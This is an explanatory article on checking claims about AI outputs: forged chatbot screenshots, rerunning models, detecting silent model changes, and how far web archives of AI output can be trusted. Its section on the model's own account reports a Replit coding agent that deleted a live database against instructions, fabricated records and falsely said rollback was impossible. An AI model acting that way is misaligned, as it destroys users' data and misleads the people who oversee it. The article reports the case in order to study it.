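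The last step is to look for independent captures. *The Use of Web Archives in Disinformation Research* (Weigle, 2023) argues that copies in several independent archives are much harder to manipulate than a screenshot. Screenshots from different people also help, particularly if they differ in details that copies of one screenshot would share, such as the number of likes or the interface language. Copies of one picture count as one piece of evidence, however many people share them. Zaki and colleagues show a fake tweet attributed to Senator Ted Cruz that appeared on Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, where one post of it received more than 14,000 retweets.

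### A forged screenshot in court

The US federal case *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* shows how much a checker can learn from the holder's account of an image. Andrea Rossbach, a nurse in New York, said her supervisor had sexually harassed her, and her main evidence was an image of text messages. She testified that she had received the messages on an old iPhone with a badly cracked screen, photographed that screen with a newer iPhone X, and later disposed of the newer phone, according to Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Maybe don’t forge texts if you want to win a lawsuit?* (2023).

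The image did not fit this account. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Emoji Version Variations Help Identify Fabricated Evidence* that it showed no cracks and none of the ink bleed that she said had damaged the screen. The older phone, an iPhone 5, might have shown whether the image was real, but the passcode she supplied never worked. The hospital's expert found that the file lacked the metadata of an iPhone X photograph, or of any photograph. The icons, contact details, font and emoji also differed from those on a real iPhone.

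The clearest contradiction was an emoji. The messages included a heart-eyes emoji in a version that Apple introduced with iOS 13, but an iPhone 5 cannot run anything later than iOS 10. Rossbach could not explain this by saying that the supervisor had a newer phone, because the receiving phone's software determines how an emoji looks, as the judge wrote in a footnote quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiff’s Fabrication of Emoji and Text Evidence Leads to Case Dismissal* (2021).

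The judge dismissed the case in August 2021 and later set the penalty at $157,026.27. eDiscovery Today's *Second Circuit Vacated Sanctions for Attorneys Representing Rossbach* (2023) reports that the appeal court upheld the dismissal and the penalty against Rossbach. The court overturned the penalty against her lawyers because the judge had not expressly found that they acted in bad faith, and it sent that question back to the lower court.

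Several of these clues worked only because Rossbach had said which phones were involved. The same picture would have been harder to disprove if it had come from an anonymous account with no explanation. An investigator with a chatbot screenshot should therefore ask which device, software version and app the holder used before mentioning any doubts. The investigator also needs to view the image as it originally appeared, because opening old messages on a new phone can redraw the emoji and make a genuine record look forged.

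### Running the model again

If no trace turns up, an investigator can test the screenshot by putting the same question to the same system, but the answer may differ by chance alone. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

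A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are, but turning it down to zero doesn't remove all the variation. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts where the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability. Even at the lowest temperature, a model can answer such a prompt with one token on one try and the other on the next. The researchers easily found these prompts for most of the commercial services they tested. Users of ordinary chatbot apps usually can't set the temperature.

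Rerunning a prompt therefore measures how often a behaviour appears. Suppose a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing each time the prompt is run in a fresh conversation. The chance that it never appears in 100 tries is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The table gives the chance of missing behaviours of different rarity.

| True rate per try | Missed in 10 tries | Missed in 100 tries | Missed in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
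|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | Under 0.01% | Practically never | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 29,956 |

A tester who sees no failures in 100 tries can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A rate in that range may still be serious in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Honest users may also disagree about what a system does. Willison reported that Grok 4 would "sometimes" search for Elon Musk's views before answering a controversial question, so one user could have a screenshot of the search while another asked the same question and saw no such search.

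These figures assume that the tester is running the same system the user did, which is often not the case. The company may have changed the model or its hidden instructions since the incident, as xAI did in July 2025. A tester who sends a prompt through the API usually bypasses the chatbot app's own instructions and any saved information about the user. Faults can also affect only some users. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. Someone who received a bad answer during that period might have been unable to reproduce it a minute later, and nobody could have reproduced it after the repair. Once a company retires a model completely, nobody can rerun the prompt on it.

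A successful rerun shows that the system can produce the behaviour, which is enough to refute a company that says it can't. It does not show that the screenshot is authentic, because a forger can copy a failure that really occurs. AI Investigations, a practitioners' site on investigating AI incidents, recommends treating reproduction findings as rates and distinguishing between the original session, a reconstruction of it, and fresh copies of the model. A useful report would also give the exact prompt, the dates and settings, and the total number of tries, including the uneventful ones, because ten alarming answers in 20 tries is a much higher rate than ten in 20,000.

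### Testing whether the model has changed

A failed rerun is more informative if the model is the same one the user had. Researchers can test this from outside by comparing many earlier answers with many later ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheap method for catching resellers who charge for one model and supply another. The method repeatedly asks a service to choose from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. Different models favour different choices, so the frequencies of their answers work like a fingerprint.

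The researchers first asked a trusted copy of each model five such questions, 1,000 times each. To test a service, they asked each question 50 times and compared the frequencies with the stored ones, using a standard chi-squared test. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services are the same. They then combined the five p-values with this formula, where T is the average over the questions:

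**T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], and combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π**

The formula gives the most weight to the smallest p-values. If one question gives 0.0001 and the other four give an uninformative 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, so one revealing question is enough. The team tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four models whose costs they studied, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. A test of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

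The test can't identify the cause of a difference, because a new system prompt or a changed setting can produce the same alarm as a different model. At the threshold Miao and colleagues used, about one in 20 tests of an unchanged service should give a false alarm, so somebody who tests every day should expect some. The test can also miss a change. If a company blocks only one embarrassing answer, the model will probably go on choosing colours as before.

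Someone also has to collect the fingerprint before the model is changed or removed. The same is true of the method that Chauvin and colleagues developed, which tracks the near-tied prompts described above because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. They tried it on 131 services and estimated that it costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's answers. Each stored fingerprint costs less than a dollar in the study's estimates, so a university or newsroom could afford to collect them every week.

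Models with open weights are far easier to check, because anyone can download and keep the files that define the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a fully accessible copy as the reference for testing an online service. It chooses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, since a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. A researcher with the weights can also calculate how likely the model is to produce the words in a screenshot after a given prompt, rather than running the prompt repeatedly until they appear by chance. The calculation still requires the right instructions and settings. A company's hosted version may also include filters and search tools that the download lacks.

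A watermark could link the text in a screenshot to a model. The provider's software slightly favours certain words as the model writes, creating a statistical pattern that a detector can find. Unlike content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a file, the pattern can survive in a screenshot because it is in the text. But Miao and colleagues point out that watermarking needs the model owner's cooperation and that an auditor can't add it afterwards. A missing watermark is evidence of forgery only if the provider marks everything it generates, and short replies may contain too few words for a clear result. Even a clear watermark would not show whether someone used a hidden prompt to stage the output.

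### Grok's published instructions

Hidden instructions are one of the main obstacles to a fair rerun, but some of Grok's are public. NPR reports that xAI published Grok's system prompt after an incident in May 2025, when the chatbot repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. xAI keeps the text on the code-sharing site GitHub, where readers can compare dated versions line by line. Outsiders could therefore see that xAI added the line about politically incorrect claims over the weekend before the Hitler posts and removed it on the Tuesday the posts appeared.

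The history allows a better experiment than asking Grok the same question again. Someone with access to the same model could run it several hundred times each with and without the line, then compare how often it produces antisemitic replies. A clear difference would show that the line can contribute to the behaviour, but not that it caused the posts on 8 July, because other instructions were also in use.

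NPR reports that the published prompt was changed on Sunday, a day before the code update that xAI blamed. If the edit came before Grok's remark about "Jewish executives" that same day, it could have caused the remark. The public history helps here because it contains a dated change that xAI left out of its explanation.

xAI still controls the record of instructions it publishes on GitHub. It decides which instructions to include, and outsiders can't confirm that the published text was in use at a given minute. The owner of a GitHub project can also rewrite its history, so copies that other people downloaded at the time are worth keeping.

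### The model's own account

Investigators who ask an AI system what happened may get a false answer, as an incident in July 2025 showed. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using a coding agent from the company Replit, which writes software and runs commands by itself. AI Investigations records that the agent deleted a live database although it had been told to take no action, and then stated that nobody could roll the database back to an earlier state. Rollback was in fact possible. The agent had also fabricated records.

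Anyone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The reliable way to test its statement was to attempt the rollback. The false statement also damaged the evidence, since an investigator had to work out which of the remaining records were real. AI Investigations found no published investigation of the case, so the public account of the agent's actions has not been independently checked against Replit's logs.

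Like Grok's conflicting answers about its own posts, a model's false account of its actions need not involve any plan to deceive. A model cannot reliably observe the computations that produced its earlier action. The agent's software may also have dropped an important instruction or command when it shortened the record of a long session to save space. The wording of the question also affects the answer, since a user who asks "Why did you panic?" supplies a motive that the model may build on.

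AI Investigations advises treating such statements as artifacts rather than testimony. They are authentic outputs, and in the Replit case the false statement about rollback was itself a failure, so an investigator should save it with the exact question that prompted it. To find out what the agent did, the investigator needs the database's logs, the backups and the list of commands the software executed. The investigator also needs to know whether the agent could write to any of these, because an agent that can fabricate records may have altered the logs too.

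A second AI-written account of the incident is also doubtful. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has a summary and an explanation that are both marked as AI-generated. The explanation refers to "permanent data loss" and does not mention the rollback. A researcher who relied on it would repeat much the same error the agent made.

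## What do web archives capture of AI output, and what do they miss?

When a page has been deleted, a web archive can supply a copy that was not made by the company or by the person offering a screenshot. The largest public archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. It works best for pages that anyone can open at a fixed web address, such as a single post on X. Private chats, phone apps and search summaries usually have no such address, so archives hold only a small and uneven part of what AI systems produce.

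### How a capture works

When someone asks a web archive to save one of Grok's replies on X, the archive's software requests the page from X's server, much as a browser would. The server returns a status code, which shows whether the request succeeded, and the page's HTML. The software then requests the images, style sheets and scripts the page needs. It saves each response in a WARC file, the standard format for web archives. An index records each response's web address, capture time and starting position in the file.

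When a reader opens the snapshot, the replay software looks up the address in the index, loads the stored files and rebuilds the page. It changes the page's links so they lead to archived files. If the archive has no copy of an image or script from the same moment, the Wayback Machine uses the one nearest in time, so a replayed page can mix parts from different dates.

The address of each Wayback Machine snapshot contains the capture time in UTC, written as 14 digits. A copy of Grok's Hitler reply made at 5.30 p.m. in New York on 8 July 2025 would have 20250708213000 in its address. According to Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*, a crawled page takes 3 to 10 hours to appear, so a researcher who finds nothing on the evening of an incident should look again the next day.

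The Wayback Machine's calendar also lists failed captures. Blue marks a success, green a redirect to another page, orange an error such as "not found", and red a fault on the server. A blue capture at noon and an orange one at 6 p.m. suggest that the page disappeared in between. The orange one could also mean that the site had started blocking the archive's requests, so the researcher should check which error it was.

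### Crawlers, requests and browser recordings

Much of the Wayback Machine comes from crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Internet Archive's standard crawler, Heritrix, downloads a page, adds the addresses in it to a queue and moves on to the next address. Heritrix is fast because it doesn't open pages in a browser, but this means it doesn't run their scripts. It also can't find a page that nothing links to, so it may never reach a Grok reply to an obscure user or a share link sent to one friend.

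People can also give an archive an address to save. The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now, Perma.cc and archive.today all open the requested page in a real browser, so they store the data that its scripts fetch. This method is much slower than crawling with Heritrix, and each request normally covers one page. Save Page Now returns a permanent address immediately, so it is a good first step for anyone who sees a harmful post. It can also store the pages that the saved page links to and a screenshot, as Internet Archive's *The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now is New and Improved* (2019) announced. The screenshot may still show the page if replay later fails.

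Perma.cc, a subscription service, lets its users mark a capture as private or delete it. It offers no public way to browse its collection and no index that outside software can query, according to *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* (2024). A researcher who knows a page's address can look for Perma.cc captures of it through a search tool that covers several archives, but can't list all the chatbot pages that other people have saved there.

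The third method is to record the page in the researcher's own browser. ArchiveWeb.page, a Chrome extension from the Webrecorder software project, stores everything a page loads while the researcher views and clicks on it, including data files and video. Webrecorder's *Interactive Archiving In Your Browser* explains that the recording stays on the researcher's computer until they share it, and that they can export it as a WARC file. Because the researcher is already signed in, the extension records the page they see, whereas an archive's server would normally get only a login form. Ace Archive's *Archiving web pages*, a guide from a small community archive, recommends making a WARC file this way when the Wayback Machine can't get past a login.

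Save Page Now may also be able to reach such pages, since its interface for other software has fields for a username and password, according to *Save Page to Wayback Machine*, the documentation for a third-party tool. But users would have to give the Internet Archive their chatbot password, and the method is unlikely to work if the login page asks for a code sent by email. Webrecorder's automated crawler, Browsertrix, is more practical for regular use because it can reuse a stored, signed-in browser profile, as a guide from Boston College describes. A newsroom could use it to record the same pages every day.

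A recording made at home is first held by the person who wants others to believe it, so outsiders may want a signature or timestamp from the moment of capture. It can also contain account details, which the user should check for before sharing the file. Users should keep the file themselves, because hosted recording services can close. Conifer, a website that recorded pages for its users, was due to become a "Tombstone" app in June 2026. *Twilight Webinar Presentation*, from Conifer's operator Rhizome, explains that Conifer's design no longer suited complicated modern sites and their defences against bots.

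### Which AI output each method can reach

| AI output | Crawler | Capture on request | Recording in the user's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bot posts | If a page the crawler visits links to the post | Usually a single post, often without the thread | The post and its thread |
| Share links | If a page the crawler visits contains the link | While the link works | While the link works |
| Search summaries | No | Unreliable | The summary that this user received |
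| Private chats | No | Rarely practical | Yes, by the account holder |
| App-only interfaces | No | No | Only if the chat also appears on a website |

Individual posts on X are easier to save than the threads around them. In the summer of 2023, X briefly required a login to view anything. It dropped the requirement for individual posts on 5 July, but visitors still have to sign in to see feeds and threads, according to Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites. Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, warns that its captures show only what X displays to people who aren't signed in, which may not include an account's latest posts. A crawler that visits the Grok account's page could therefore miss new replies.

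A snapshot of a Grok reply may also lack the question above it, so anyone archiving the reply should submit the address of each earlier post as well, or record the whole thread while signed in.

Google's AI Overviews appear only in response to a query, and the Internet Archive's crawlers don't type queries into search boxes. Someone could submit the address of a results page to the archive's Save Page Now tool, but Google would then be responding to the archive's server, which might receive a different summary or none. Someone who wants to preserve the summary they were given should record it in their own browser.

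The Internet Archive has begun making its own records of chatbot answers and search summaries. In November 2025, Gold's CNN article *Inside the old church where one trillion webpages are being saved* reported that staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news and recording the answers. Graham's 2026 *Ask Me Twice (Memory in the age of ephemeral AI)* describes a project that puts questions to many chatbots on a schedule and saves the exchanges, including some with several turns, in the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, calls the project a work in progress. These records could show that a chatbot was giving a wrong medical answer in the week a user complained about it, but they won't contain the user's own conversation.

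Outsiders depend on the account holder for records of private chats. According to Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information*, the Wayback Machine does not archive chat systems or pages that require a password. A user can record a chat by starting the recording and then reloading the conversation, so that the provider's server sends the text again and the WARC file includes its response. If a conversation exists only inside a phone app, web recording tools have no page to record, and the user may have to rely on screenshots or a video of the screen.

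### The shared ChatGPT conversations

A share link gives a private chat a public address, and more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations reached the Wayback Machine this way. When users created a link, they could tick a box that allowed search engines to list the conversation. Many did not understand the consequences, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them*. At the end of July 2025, after people noticed the chats in Google's results, OpenAI withdrew the option. A senior executive called the option a "short-lived experiment". OpenAI also had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index.

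OpenAI's help page changed too. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* quotes an archived version from 26 April 2025, which answered "No" to the question of whether shared links would show up in public search results. The later page no longer had that text, but outsiders could still quote the assurance because an archive had saved it.

Removing a page from Google's index doesn't affect archived copies. Digital Digging, working with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, found the 110,000 conversations in the Wayback Machine on the day of OpenAI's clean-up. Finding them took little technical skill. *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* gives a single index query that lists every archived address beginning with chatgpt.com/share. The Wayback Machine doesn't offer full-text search of archived pages, so anyone looking for a particular name or phrase would have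 had to download the conversations first.

Clicking "share" created a public page, and the conversation entered the archive only if a crawler found the link or somebody submitted it. Digital Digging overstated this when it wrote that users who clicked "share" were creating a permanent record. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many links users had created, so the 110,000 could be a large or a tiny share of them.

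Other chatbots had the same problem. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported a researcher's count for several services. julian-b.xyz's *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025) gives a total of 143,142 chats from Grok, ChatGPT, Mistral, Qwen, Claude and Copilot. The blogger took the addresses from the Internet Archive's index but downloaded the conversations from the chatbot companies' own servers, sometimes by bypassing a bot check. The total therefore counts chats that were still live, and it doesn't show how many the Wayback Machine could replay after a company took them down.

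A later download is better evidence of that. The Washington Post obtained 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive itself for *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, published in November 2025. In its methodology, which *ChatGPT usage* reproduces, the Post credits the list of links to Henk van Ess, who writes Digital Digging. If this was the list of 110,000, about 85% of the conversations were still retrievable from the archive.

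The archived copies appear to still be online. In August 2025, Graham told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked the Internet Archive to exclude the share pages, and that the Archive would "probably" agree if it did. There seems to be no later report of such a request. Researchers would still have other copies if the Archive excluded the pages now. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Wayback Machine to find share links and published 142,808 conversations from five chatbots. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, used a version of that dataset with 129,584 conversations, which its researchers downloaded in August 2026.

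These collections can reveal behaviour that a company has since changed. The Washington Post found about 17,500 ChatGPT answers that began by affirming what the user had written, with words such as "yes" or "correct". That was roughly ten times as many as began with a "no", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*. ChatGPT's share pages also let Yan and colleagues recover the model's name and the time of nearly every message, which a screenshot usually lacks. A researcher could use those times to find chats from the week in April 2025 when OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update was live, though there may be too few chats to measure the update's effect.

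Shared chats are not a representative sample, because people choose what to share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages in ShareChat, compared with 5.18% in WildChat, whose users got free chatbot access in return for letting researchers keep their logs. Yan and colleagues suggest that people tend to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. ShareChat also covers companies very unevenly, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. Part of this gap reflects how often people share each chatbot's answers, and part may come from how the links reached the archive.

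ShareChat is weaker evidence for a single disputed conversation. Its software converted each page into structured text and removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, so its records no longer match what the company's server sent. Someone who needs to prove what one chat contained should use the archived page, if it replays.

### Snapshots without the content

An archive can list many snapshots of a page without having captured its content. In 2019 Instagram began to redirect visitors who weren't signed in to a login page. *Examining the Challenges in Archiving Instagram* looked at 1,682 snapshots of the 25 most-followed accounts in Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. The proportion that replayed fell sharply in 2019, and captures of the login page rose that August. The Wayback Machine showed a similar pattern. If a chatbot company put its share pages behind a login, new snapshots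 would probably fail the same way, although older ones would survive.

On many modern sites, the server first sends a nearly empty page, and scripts in that page then request the text, usually as files in a data format called JSON. Heritrix stores the nearly empty page but doesn't run the scripts, so it never requests the text. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) notes that missing JSON files have made snapshots of Twitter's newer design hard to replay.

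According to julian-b.xyz, some chatbot share pages include the conversation in the page itself, while others, including those for Qwen and Copilot, load it through a separate request. A Heritrix capture of a Qwen or Copilot link may therefore show that the page existed without preserving any of the conversation. Save Page Now is more likely to capture the conversation because it uses a browser.

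Archived news sites have similar problems. Weigle and colleagues found almost 15,000 snapshots of CNN's front page from 2015 and 2016 in which part of the page was more than two days too old or too new. Someone who saves an AI output should open the snapshot straight away and read it through. If the text is missing, they can still make a browser recording while the original is online.

### Removal requests

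An archived page may not stay public. According to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request*, a request to exclude a page can come from whoever held the domain name, the site's hosting account, or the social media account that posted the material. For Grok's deleted posts, that appears to include both X, which holds the domain, and xAI, which controls the Grok account. xAI could therefore ask the Archive to hide the last public copy of the posts. There is no public report that it has done so, and the Archive does not promise to grant requests.

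Some removal requests are justified. Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* provides a separate route for people who appear in intimate images published without their consent. Victims of the sexualised pictures Grok generated could presumably use it.

Guides disagree about whether a site can also remove old captures through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Aarhus University's *Internet Archive Save Page Now* warns that the Internet Archive applies these rules retroactively, so a saved page may later become unavailable. But the Boston College guide notes that the Archive announced in April 2017 that it would stop relying on robots.txt. The Archive's help pages still list the file as a reason for missing sites. Either way, researchers can't be sure that a snapshot will last.

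Saving the page in a second archive reduces the risk of losing it, especially if that archive has different rules. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (Zannettou et al., 2018) reported that archive.today, then better known as archive.is, complied only with copyright complaints, and did so inconsistently. This made its copies harder for both companies and victims to remove.

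### Sites that block the Internet Archive

Since 2025, several sites useful for checking AI incidents have begun restricting the Internet Archive's access because they fear that AI companies will take their content from it. In August 2025, Reddit found that AI companies had scraped its content through the Wayback Machine and limited the Archive to Reddit's homepage, according to a Verge report that Willison quotes. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that The New York Times added one of the Archive's crawlers to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025 and confirmed that it was "hard blocking" the Archive.

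The blocking then spread. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) reported in January that the Financial Times and many Gannett newspapers were also blocking or limiting access. In April, Wired's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cited a count of 23 major news sites that blocked a crawler the Archive commonly uses. By May, Nieman Lab had found that more than 340 local news outlets limited access. The Guardian still allows the crawler but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, so the Archive may hold copies that researchers can't easily open.

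These blocks remove evidence that helps explain an AI output, though they don't stop anyone from saving a ChatGPT share link or a post on X. For example, the glue-on-pizza answer apparently came from Reddit. If Google's system repeated a new Reddit comment today and the author then deleted it, there might be no archived page to show where the advice came from. News articles can also change, as the New York Times' report on AI Overviews did, and outsiders may have no snapshots for comparing versions of the newspaper's future articles.

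The Wayback Machine was already capturing less news before most of these blocks came to light. *Wayback Machine*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that captures of news publications fell 87% between May and October 2025. Grok's antisemitic posts appeared in July, so snapshots of the first news reports about them may be scarcer than usual. Much of the drop may have had causes other than blocking, since the New York Times changed its robots.txt file only afterwards.

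The Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* calls the publishers' concerns unfounded because none of those who spoke to Nieman Lab could show that an AI company had taken their content from the Archive. Calling the concerns unfounded goes too far if Reddit did find such scraping. The share-link collections also show that outsiders can use the Archive's index to gather hundreds of thousands of pages. The Archive now restricts bulk downloading and works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. These measures may reassure publishers, but they could also make it harder for researchers to build another collection like ShareChat.

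### How much of X is archived?

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate at which web archives capture posts on X, or Grok's replies in particular. The best recent figure is for the web more generally. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that the Wayback Machine had about 72% of a large sample of web addresses. Roughly a quarter of the sampled addresses no longer worked, and the archive had copies of about three in five of those. The analysis relied on status codes and did not check page contents, so it could have counted a login page or an empty script-built page as a successful capture.

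The figure for X could be very different, because coverage depends heavily on which addresses a study samples. Zannettou and colleagues cite one study that found archived copies for between 35% and 90% of addresses, depending on where the addresses came from, and another that found the Wayback Machine is biased towards prominent pages. The closest figure for X is 4%, which Zaki and colleagues found in a non-random sample of posts.

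Web archives probably cover notorious posts better than ordinary ones. Zannettou and colleagues examined 21.5 million captures that archive.today made between 2015 and 2017. About 1.2 million were of Twitter pages, more than for any other site except the Internet Archive's own. The researchers think people saved social media posts because they expected the posts to disappear. If users treat AI posts the same way, archives will contain a larger share of Grok's most offensive replies than of its routine ones, so counting archived replies would overstate how often Grok is offensive.

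WS-DL wrote in 2025 that, without the free API, "to study Twitter is to study archived Twitter". While posts are still up, researchers can also pay to collect them. Migliarini and colleagues collected their 182,707 threads involving Grok through twitterapi.io, a commercial data service.

A researcher could use the post numbers that Migliarini and colleagues released to measure the Wayback Machine's coverage of Grok replies. The researcher could turn each number into a web address, look it up in the archive's index, and open a random sample of the snapshots to see whether the reply's text appears. This would give a coverage rate for replies that were still online when the team collected them. For replies that xAI had already deleted, the researcher would need a separate list of addresses, perhaps from links in news stories and other users' posts.

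## How far can a web archive's copy be trusted?

A web archive's copy of a deleted Grok reply may not match the original. The people who run the archive can edit its snapshots, and the owner of the original site can sometimes change what those snapshots display. Replay software can also accidentally alter a page's appearance.

### archive.today, February 2026

An anonymous operator runs archive.today, which archives pages on demand. The blogger Jani Patokallio had written about the operator's aliases. In January 2026, visitors who opened the site's CAPTCHA page, which checks that they are human, unknowingly ran a script that flooded Patokallio's blog with requests. On 7 February, editors of the English Wikipedia opened a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the archive.

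The discussion changed on 18 February, when evidence emerged that the operator had also altered snapshots. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that the operator had replaced one of their own aliases with the blogger's name. On 20 February, the editors agreed to deprecate the site and remove links to it. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 such links on about 400,000 pages.

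According to Tom's Hardware, the altered snapshots included a third party's blog post that Patokallio had cited in his own article about the attack. A Hacker News commenter described a temporary find-and-replace that changed the alias "Nora Puchreiner" to "Jani Patokallio", and a similar change to the signed-in account name on archived pages from Twitter, Instagram and Blogger. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but this one linked to copies of the altered pages in Megalodon, a Japanese archive that archive.today's operator does not control. One item of Wikipedia's own evidence is harder to check because, according to a comment on the discussion forum Lemmy, it was redacted for revealing personal information.

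One Wikipedia editor objected that this was a single case in unusual circumstances, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering. Mitchsavl replied that the operator already had a history of misconduct. Wikipedia had blacklisted the site in 2013, after an unapproved bot added links to it, and reversed that decision in 2016. A few days earlier, Mitchsavl had argued to a different critic that an operator who would alter pages in a feud might alter many more with an automated tool.

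The objection is fair on the current evidence, since nobody seems to have shown that the operator changed the substance of pages unconnected with the feud. But someone who can replace a name across many snapshots can presumably edit any of them, and people might never notice a one-word change to a Grok reply. An archive.today snapshot of that reply is probably genuine, because the operator has no known quarrel with xAI or its critics, but it is not sufficient evidence by itself.

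Many Wikipedia editors opposed removing the links because some sources survive only on archive.today. The same may be true of some AI outputs, since the site rarely agrees to take pages down. A researcher who finds the only copy there should save that page in another archive. Comparing the two copies will then show any edits made after the second was saved, but not earlier ones.

Researchers had anticipated a dishonest archive years earlier. WS-DL's *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) gives the example of "Michael's Evil Wayback", a mock private archive. It captured a NASA page on carbon dioxide in July 2017 and displayed an altered version by October.

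### Why the hash of an archived page changes

The obvious way to detect such edits is to hash a snapshot, then hash it again later and compare the results. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested this on 16,627 snapshots from 17 public archives. They replayed each one 39 times between 16 November 2017 and 11 January 2019. (The abstract gives the period as 442 days, but those dates span 422.)

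The archived pages in this study had an average of 42 files besides the main one. To get one hash for a whole page, the researchers hashed each file's contents, its archive address and some of the technical information sent with it. They then repeatedly combined these hashes and hashed the results until one remained. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a researcher trace a change in the final hash back to the file responsible.

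Of the snapshots, 14,707 (88.45%) had at least two different hashes, meaning the archives did not replay them identically each time, and 2,670 gave a different hash on every replay. About 40% had changed by the second replay. For the Wayback Machine alone, 92.4% had more than one hash.

Normal replay changes a page, because the archive rewrites links and usually adds a banner, which may contain the current date. Aturban and colleagues excluded the banners and, where an archive also supplied the original text, used that instead of the rewritten version. The 88.45% figure was calculated after these precautions and had several other causes.

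| Cause | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| A script chooses content at random | A US Fish and Wildlife Service page displayed one of three header images |
| The archive fills a gap | Replaying a page with a missing photograph prompted the Wayback Machine to fetch it from the live web, and it appeared the next day |
| The archive substitutes a capture from another date | A request for a church's home page from August 2008 returned a 2009 version six weeks later |
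| Another company's software edits the page | Cloudflare, which delivered Perma.cc's pages, disguised email addresses differently each time |
| The archive changes its own address | archive.today's links used different versions of its domain name |
| A transfer fails | An image arrived incomplete |

The church's home page is the most worrying example for a researcher because its main text came from a different date than the one requested. The Wayback Machine redirects the browser when it substitutes another date, so the reader should check the 14-digit timestamp in the address after the page loads.

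A changed hash is therefore almost no evidence of tampering. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with a snapshot, and that tampering always changes the hash. If the hashes of 88.45% of untouched snapshots also change, a changed hash should raise that estimate only to about 1.1%. An unchanged hash is much more useful, because it shows that the replayed files are the same as when someone first hashed them.

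These problems come from replay and don't affect the hash of a stored WARC file. The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files and of individual responses inside them, but outsiders generally can't download the files to check them against the hashes. The hashes also come from the organisation that holds the files, so an intruder might be able to change both.

Researchers can get closer to the stored material by adding "id_" after the timestamp in a Wayback Machine address, which returns the page without rewritten links or a banner. Someone checking a Grok reply could hash only the file that contains its words, which avoids most of the causes in the table. However, some archives don't offer an original version, and others alter it. David Rosenthal, a specialist in digital preservation, argues in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) that legal evidence and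 other critical uses should rest on the stored source, not on an image of the replayed page. Researchers who made their own WARC recording can hash it and give others the file.

### Attacks that change what a snapshot displays

An outsider can sometimes change what readers see without touching the archive's files. In the 2017 study *Rewriting History*, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner demonstrated this on a 2011 Wayback Machine snapshot of reuters.com. The page used material from another domain, projecthaile.com, which nobody owned anymore. The researchers bought the domain and used it to replace text and images for everyone who viewed the snapshot, then switched the attack off.

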